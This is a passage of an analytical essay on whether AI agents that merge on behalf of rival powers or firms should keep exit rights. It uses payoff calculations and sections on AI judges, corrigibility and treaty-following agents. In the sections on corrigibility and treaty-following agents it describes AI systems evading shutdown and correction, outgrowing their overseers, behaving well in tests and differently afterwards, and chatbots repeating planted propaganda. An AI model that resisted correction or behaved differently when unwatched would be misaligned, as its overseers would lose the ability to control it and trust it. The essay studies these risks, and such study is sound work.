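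The chance of a false release probably rises with the stakes. The winner would gain 5,000 units by leaving, while both sides together own only 20 when they appoint the judge. A promised bribe may not be very persuasive, since a side about to control everything would have little reason to pay it afterwards, but the winner could also threaten or tamper with the judge. Forethought notes that capturing an enforcer strong enough to bind great powers has always been the biggest prize. Forethought is more hopeful about an enforcer run by AI systems, because both sides could design them together and check their motives.

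Several judges are better than one if they fail independently. Suppose each of three judges has a 10% chance of approving a false claim. If two must agree, the chance of a false release falls to 2.8% and the merger is worth about 4,480 units instead of 3,400. Requiring all three lowers the chance of a false release to 0.1%, but if each judge recognises a genuine claim 90% of the time, a genuine claim would then succeed only 73% of the time. Three copies of the same AI model would probably make the same mistakes and fall to the same attack, so they could be little better than one.

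### AI judges

Forethought describes how two people could use an AI system to settle a bet on a philosophical question, and the same procedure would suit a dispute over whether a party may leave a merger. The parties agree in advance on a developer they both roughly trust, the wording of the question, the date, and tests of fairness and rigour that the model must pass. The model, which may not exist yet when they sign, then rules for one side or declares the question undecided. Forethought argues that such a judge would have no personal ties to the parties, that outsiders could examine its biases more easily than a person's, and that it could earn a reputation by answering many similar questions. Forethought concedes that the parties would have to negotiate over the model and the wording.

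Leskelä argues that no single agent could secretly bias an arbitrator that several had built together, and that it might be worth the resources it uses because agents would need it mainly during an unstable early period, before they had made their most valuable commitments. A judge of exit claims would be needed for as long as the merger lasted, since a member could make a claim at any time.

There is little direct evidence. Wyse and colleagues' board game had poor results with a judge model, but these seem to reflect vague terms more than biased judges, since the agents tended to misread what their contracts covered.

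### Mistakes and regrets

Forethought also proposes letting a judge void a deal if at least one party seriously misjudged its terms, given what anyone could have known when it was signed. In extreme cases, courts may already release a party that signed under threat, relied on a basic error of fact, or accepted grossly one-sided terms. Poor judgement alone isn't enough, but Forethought would consider going further than courts do for deals over future resources. The parties could also agree in the deal itself that a future AI model may cancel it if the model finds that it was badly conceived.

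Such a judge must tell a mistake from a regret. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, unfamiliar with shares and living through hyperinflation, sold theirs almost at once for very little. Many of them plausibly made a mistake even by the standards of the time. Someone who understood the vouchers, sold at a fair price and later saw the price rise would only regret the sale.

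In the race, the winner will certainly regret the even split, which leaves it with 5,000 fewer units. Signing was not a mistake, because at the time the split was worth fifty times as much to it as the gamble. But it can claim that it misread the odds. If the evidence at the time gave it a 95% chance of winning, racing was worth about 6,310 units and the split was a bad deal. A judge that knows who won may find the old evidence for that side more convincing than it was.

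An AI judge could avoid hindsight in a way that a human can't. The parties could store a model with no information from after the signing and have it assess the deal on the evidence available then. But that model would also lack the later understanding that Forethought hopes will expose bad deals. A newer model could work from a sealed record of what the parties knew, but the request to exit would reveal the outcome, because only a side that would do better without the deal will ask.

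If the rule wrongly excuses the winner one time in twenty, the merger is worth about 4,100 units to each side instead of 5,000. The members can avoid most of that loss by having the judge review the deal once, on a fixed date, whether or not anyone asks. The review should come early, because the gain from replacing a voided deal shrinks as the odds become less even. While the odds are even, the two sides can sign a better deal and share a gain of 9,800 units over racing. On Forethought's figures, that gain falls to 6,016 once the odds are 90 to 10, and to 879 at 99 to 1. A side that doesn't yet know it will win also has no reason to claim a mistake it didn't make, because leaving would only put it back in a race it might lose.

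## How much reversibility is worth keeping

An exit right lets members escape a merger that was a mistake, but it also lets a winner abandon one that was sound. Whether the right is worth having depends on how likely each event is and how much harm it would do. The numbers from the race between two powers allow a rough calculation, but only as an illustration, because nobody knows how often mergers of AI agents would go wrong.

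### The break-even point

Suppose the two powers merge their delegates on an even split. With probability m the merger is a mistake, for example because the merged agent pursues neither side's goals. Members who are locked in then get 1 unit each, the same as the loser of the race, while members who can leave go back to the gamble, worth 100 units. If the merger is sound, each member gets 5,000 units, unless there is an exit right and the winner uses it. The winner does so with probability q, which puts both members back in the gamble.

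With logarithmic utility, 5,000 units count as 3.699, 100 as 2 and 1 as 0. A permanent merger is therefore worth

3.699(1 − m)

and a merger with an exit right is worth

(1 − m)[3.699(1 − q) + 2q] + 2m.

The difference between them is 2m − 1.699q(1 − m). The exit right gains 2 whenever the merger is a mistake and loses 1.699 whenever a winner walks out of a sound one. Keeping it is better when

q < 1.18 × m/(1 − m).

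| Chance that the merger is a mistake | Keep the exit right if q is below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 20% | 29% |
| 30% | 50% |

Under a standing exit right, the winner would always leave, so q is 1 and the right is worth keeping only when m exceeds about 46%. Two powers that thought a merger was that likely to fail would have little reason to attempt it.

The result depends on how bad a mistake is. If a failed merger left each member 10 units instead of 1, the limit on q at m = 10% would fall from 13% to 6.5%. If it left each 100, they would gain nothing by leaving. The members must also notice the mistake while they can still leave. If they notice only half their mistakes in time, every limit in the table halves.

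The same calculation can compare different exit terms. The next table uses an assumed 10% chance of a mistake and the judges' error rates from the earlier examples of false release.

| Exit terms | Mistakes escaped | Sound mergers the winner leaves | Approximate value to each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | none | none | 2,130 units |
| Exit at any time | all | all | 100 |
| One judge must approve | 90% | 10% | 2,270 |
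| Two of three independent judges must approve | 97% | 3% | 3,020 |
| Both members must agree | 50% (assumed) | none | 2,690 |

Relying on a single judge who errs one time in ten is barely better than making the merger permanent, but a panel of three is considerably better. If the chance of a mistake is below about 9%, the merger's members do better to require all three judges to agree, even though such a panel would reject some genuine claims.

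### Risk and the size of the stakes

Members regain 1.18 times as much utility by escaping a mistake as they lose when a winner leaves, though this ratio depends on how they value resources. People who are less averse to risk should keep more reversibility.

| How members value resources | Figure that replaces 1.18 | Limit on q when m is 10% | Free exit beats permanence when m is above |
|---|---|---|---|
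| Every unit equally | no limit | none | 0% |
| By the square root | 2.45 | 27% | 29% |
| By the logarithm | 1.18 | 13% | 46% |
| Almost solely by avoiding the worst outcome | 1.00 | 11% | 50% |

The figure never drops below 1, provided that a failed merger is no better than losing the race. Escaping a mistaken merger turns certain ruin into an even chance of ruin, and a winner's departure from a sound merger turns safety into an even chance of ruin, so the two matter equally to someone who cares only about avoiding ruin. Anyone who also places some value on winning gains more from the escape and loses less from the departure. So however much the members dislike risk, they should keep an exit right if a mistaken merger is more likely than a sound one that the winner abandons.

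The case for keeping the right to exit is much stronger when the stakes are smaller. In Forethought's milder example, where the loser keeps 25 units, the figure is 6.2 if a failed merger also leaves each member with 25. At m = 10%, the members should keep the right unless the winner would leave more than 68% of the time. Once m passes 14%, the right is worth keeping even if the winner would always leave. The shipping company and the port operator are probably closer to this case.

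### When one side is stronger

The two sides want different terms when their odds of winning differ. With logarithmic utility, acting alone is worth four times a side's chance of winning, so the stronger side loses less when the merger ends. The limits on q below assume an even split and a 10% chance of a mistake.

| Chances of winning | Stronger side wants an exit right if q is below | Weaker side wants one if q is below |
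|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 13% | 13% |
| 60 to 40 | 21% | 8% |
| 80 to 20 | 71% | 3% |
| 90 to 10 | any level | 1% |

When the sides' chances of winning are 80% and 20% and q is between 3% and 71%, the stronger side wants the exit right and the weaker side doesn't. The earlier finding that a right to leave can reassure the weaker side came from a case where the stronger side could rewrite the terms after joining, whereas this calculation gives both sides the same risk of a mistake. A weaker side that can't inspect the joint design, or expects its partner to tamper with it, should use a higher m. If its chance of winning is 20% and q is 10%, it wants the exit right once it thinks the merger is more than about 27% likely to fail it.

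Permanence can also prevent the merger. A side with a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of being locked into a mistake would join a permanent merger only if it got all 10,000 units, but with an exit right it would accept an even split. The weaker side would also gain. Even if the winner abandoned half of all sound mergers, joining would be worth about 77 units to the weaker side, compared with 2.5 for racing alone.

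### Can an agent that people can recall merge at all?

AI safety researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In 2019 Dai argued that this could rule out merging. If people must be able to shut down an agent and every successor it helps to build, the agent seemingly can't merge with one that is not corrigible or that answers to different people. Dai expected merging to be an efficient way to cooperate, so AIs that couldn't merge might lose out to those that could. He concluded that safety methods meant to keep an AI competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate.

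The difficulty is that corrigibility requirements extend to successors. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates one of the conditions Soares and colleagues set out in 2015, that an agent preserve its programmers' ability to correct or shut it down as the system evolves. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) more directly requires any sub-agent or successor to respect shutdown commands. A merged agent is a successor to both delegates. If only the port operator's delegate is corrigible, the shipping company would have to hand its fleet to an agent that the port operator can switch off.

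If both delegates are corrigible, the firms can merge, but they have to decide who may recall the merged agent. If either firm can shut it down alone, each can halt its partner's business as well as its own, which is more than an exit right. If each can withdraw only its own assets, each has a standing exit right. If both must agree, they can correct mistakes that both recognise, but each gives up the control it had over its own delegate. So Dai's obstacle doesn't rule out a merger, but it makes the firms give up some control or some commitment. In the race, that is a large sacrifice, because a merger that either side can cancel is worth no more than the gamble.

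One objection to Dai is that cooperative agents don't necessarily outcompete others, because a selfish agent can take the benefits of cooperation without cooperating in return. Dai replied that he meant cooperation with a way to make it mutual. His reply answers the objection for the partners in a merger, but not for a merged agent that keeps its promises to exploitative outsiders.

The case for keeping the power to recall is that early judgements about an agent's goals may be wrong. *Core Safety Values* describes corrigibility as an alternative to writing down the whole of human morality, since designers need not get every value right if the system stays open to correction. In the calculation, this position corresponds to a large m. Dai worries about the gains lost when nobody can count on the merger, and the two positions could both be right.

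Recall is worth having only if it works when needed. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) notes that a corrigible superintelligent agent would be accepting constraints it could overcome. Those constraints would hold only if the agent wanted to accept them, which requires solving the alignment problem first; if its design made evasion impossible, which nobody has shown how to do at that level; or if it were not capable enough to evade them. The paper adds that such an agent might accept correction because keeping people's trust benefits it too. It notes that emergency powers, from the Roman dictatorship onward, have tended to expand when the conditions restraining them weakened. Similarly, a merged agent that outgrows its members could gradually make their exit right useless. If members could escape only 30% of mistakes, the limit on q at m = 10% would be about 4%.

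Better oversight may even increase an agent's reason to resist. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models bargaining between people who value control over an AI and an AI with goals of its own. Let c be the weight people put on control, ρ the chance that full control would lead them to correct the AI, and α the weight the AI gives to people's interests. When the AI has nearly all the bargaining power and its goal is fully met, it accepts control only if

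α ≥ ρ/(ρ + c).

With c = 0.2, the AI needs an α of at least 0.33 if ρ is 10%, and at least 0.71 if ρ is 50%. The exact values depend on how one measures the two sides' payoffs, so the only result that matters is that the required α rises with ρ. For a merger, this is another reason for members to keep the means of leaving out of the agent's control.

### Committing early or waiting

If leaving is most useful while the merged agent is weak, the timing of the merger matters as much as its terms. Forethought argues that some deals must happen early or never, because they depend on neither side knowing who will win. Under its assumptions, any delay reduces the gain from a deal on average.

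For example, suppose one side has an 80% chance of winning today, and next year's news will move that chance to either 99% or 61%, with equal probability. A deal today would gain the two sides a total of about 8,410 units over what they would accept instead of going alone. Next year the gain will be either 880 or 9,690, an average of about 5,280. If the sides always divide the gain equally, the stronger side prefers to wait, because waiting is worth about 7,000 units to it and a deal now is worth 5,790. For the weaker side, waiting is worth about 1,470 and a deal now is worth 4,210. The weaker side can therefore offer slightly more than 7,000 units today and keep nearly 3,000, which leaves both better off than if they had waited.

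Mohseni reaches a similar conclusion about people and AI systems, for a different reason. People have leverage while AI depends on what they supply, or while they can inflict losses on it that are large relative to what it can produce. Mohseni assumes that both kinds of leverage fade as AI becomes more capable. Suppose people and an AI now split a yearly output of 6 equally. Output could grow to 20, but by then the AI would need people so little that they would get only 2. People who foresee this stop the growth and keep their 3, although both sides would prefer 5 for people and 15 for the AI. If the AI could commit to that split beforehand, people would let the growth continue.

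Mohseni therefore recommends building commitment devices while people can still halt the transition, since later terms would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. The devices must hold against a party that may later outthink whoever enforces them. Mohseni models humanity and AI as two parties, not two delegates merging, but the lesson carries over. A port operator should settle its weight in the merged agent, and secure its means of leaving, while the shipping company still needs the port's berths.

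Forethought takes seriously the concern that merging early would mean making enormous decisions before people understand them. Suppose that waiting would cut the chance of a mistake in a permanent merger from 20% to 10%, and that the odds, and so the even split, would stay the same unless the race ended first. Merging now is worth 0.8 × 3.699, or 2.96 in utility. Merging later is worth 3.33, but if the race ends while the sides wait, they get only the gamble, worth 2. Waiting is better if the chance of the race ending first is below 28%, so merging as early as possible is not always right, even when the prize is vast.

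An exit right that expires could replace some of the waiting. The members would merge now, be free to leave for a fixed period, and then be bound permanently. While neither side is close to certain of winning, the right does little harm, since a leader stays until its odds pass about 92%. If half of all mistakes come to light within the period, the right raises the value of merging at a 20% risk of a mistake from 910 units to about 1,440. But a leader facing the deadline would leave at about 82%, because staying would lock it in with some risk of a mistake remaining. The period should therefore end before the odds are likely to move that far. An expiring right also does nothing about a merged agent that behaves well until the deadline and badly afterwards.

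Letting the merger itself expire has the opposite effect. Forethought suggests time-limited deals that the parties renegotiate in stages, and cites the 1959 Antarctic Treaty as a precedent. The treaty provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would prove. But an expiring merger gives a side that has grown stronger a way out when it is most likely to want one. That side will demand better terms, and two sides that expect this may race to gain an advantage beforehand.

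### Merging only part

Members could also limit the damage from a mistake by merging less. Suppose the two powers permanently merge a share of the eventual 10,000 units, split that share evenly, and leave the rest to the race. If the merger fails, they lose only what they merged.

| Share merged for good | Value to each side if a mistake is impossible | Value if a mistake has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
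| None | 100 units | 100 units |
| 10% | 2,180 | 1,590 |
| 50% | 4,330 | 2,870 |
| 75% | 4,840 | 3,070 |
| 100% | 5,000 | 2,130 |

With logarithmic utility, most of the benefit comes from not ending up with almost nothing, and a modest guaranteed share is enough to prevent that. When mistakes are possible, permanently merging three quarters of the prize is better than permanently merging all of it. It is also slightly better than a complete merger with the panel of three judges, and it needs no judge. Forethought suggests a related safeguard for deals between individuals, which is to cap the share of their future resources they may commit, perhaps at 10%.

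The weakness of this solution is that the race continues, and a decisive winner might seize the merged share too unless the merged agent is able to defend it. The powers would therefore do better to choose what to merge by function than by quantity, starting with whatever could let one of them win. Forethought cites a 2025 proposal by Goldstein and Salib that rival powers develop frontier AI jointly. Each power could then keep its own delegates for everything else, and a mistake in the joint project would not destroy those delegates.

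For ordinary firms the problem is milder but more constant. If the shipping company and the port operator merge only their scheduling, the merged agent can't stop the port operator from promising its best cranes to other customers. Each firm shares the proceeds of the merged business but keeps all the proceeds of its separate one, so it has a reason to move effort to the separate one. The division works best where the merged function is easy to separate and hard to bypass.

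### Binding agents without merging them

Two powers could keep their agents separate and bind both to the same rules. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, proposes agents that carry out their own state's instructions but refuse any action that would breach a designated treaty. Before acting, the agent would identify the treaty provisions that might apply and interpret them, consulting further sources or the rulings of an agreed tribunal if the text was unclear. It would then estimate the risk of a breach. If the risk exceeded an agreed level, it would refuse and look for another way to reach its goal.

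A treaty of this kind could forbid the moves that let a winner take everything, or oblige the leader to share its gains. It would forgo the gains from pooling the two sides' knowledge and assets, but a mistake would do less harm because each side would keep its own agents and resources. Such a treaty can therefore be almost permanent. Suppose a bad treaty leaves each power with the equivalent of 50 units instead of 1. At m = 10%, a right to withdraw is then worth keeping only if the winner would abuse it less than 2% of the time.

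The article says that treaty-following agents might make some commitments, such as sharing the benefits of AI, "(potentially) nearly irrevocable". But it leaves open when such treaties should allow withdrawal, and using these agents doesn't settle that question. If the treaty allows withdrawal on notice, the agents would presumably stop following it when the notice runs out. If it doesn't, the state may still be able to switch them off and use others. *Treaty-Following AI* lists hidden data centres and nominally private agents among the ways a state might evade its obligations, and asks how a treaty could bind each new generation of models. A state that can replace its agents can leave whatever the treaty's terms, unlike a merger member that has shut down its delegate and handed over its assets.

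The agents' reading of the treaty could also weaken the commitment. When a clause is ambiguous, each state will want its agents to choose the reading that favours it. Someone might also plant false evidence of how states have applied the treaty, and agents could rely on it. The article describes a network of pro-Russian websites that produced up to 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence AI models. In tests it also describes, leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims at least a third of the time. A tribunal could give both sides' agents a common reading, but the states may withdraw if its rulings drift too far from what they intended.

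Current AI systems aren't reliable enough for any of this, as *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges. They can behave well in tests and differently afterwards, and the reasoning they write down is not always the reasoning that produced their decision. But two states could try treaty-following agents on a narrow subject, such as a ban on entering each other's power grids, and learn how often the agents misread the rules before trusting them with more. Agents can't try out a permanent merger in this way, though they can try a partial one.
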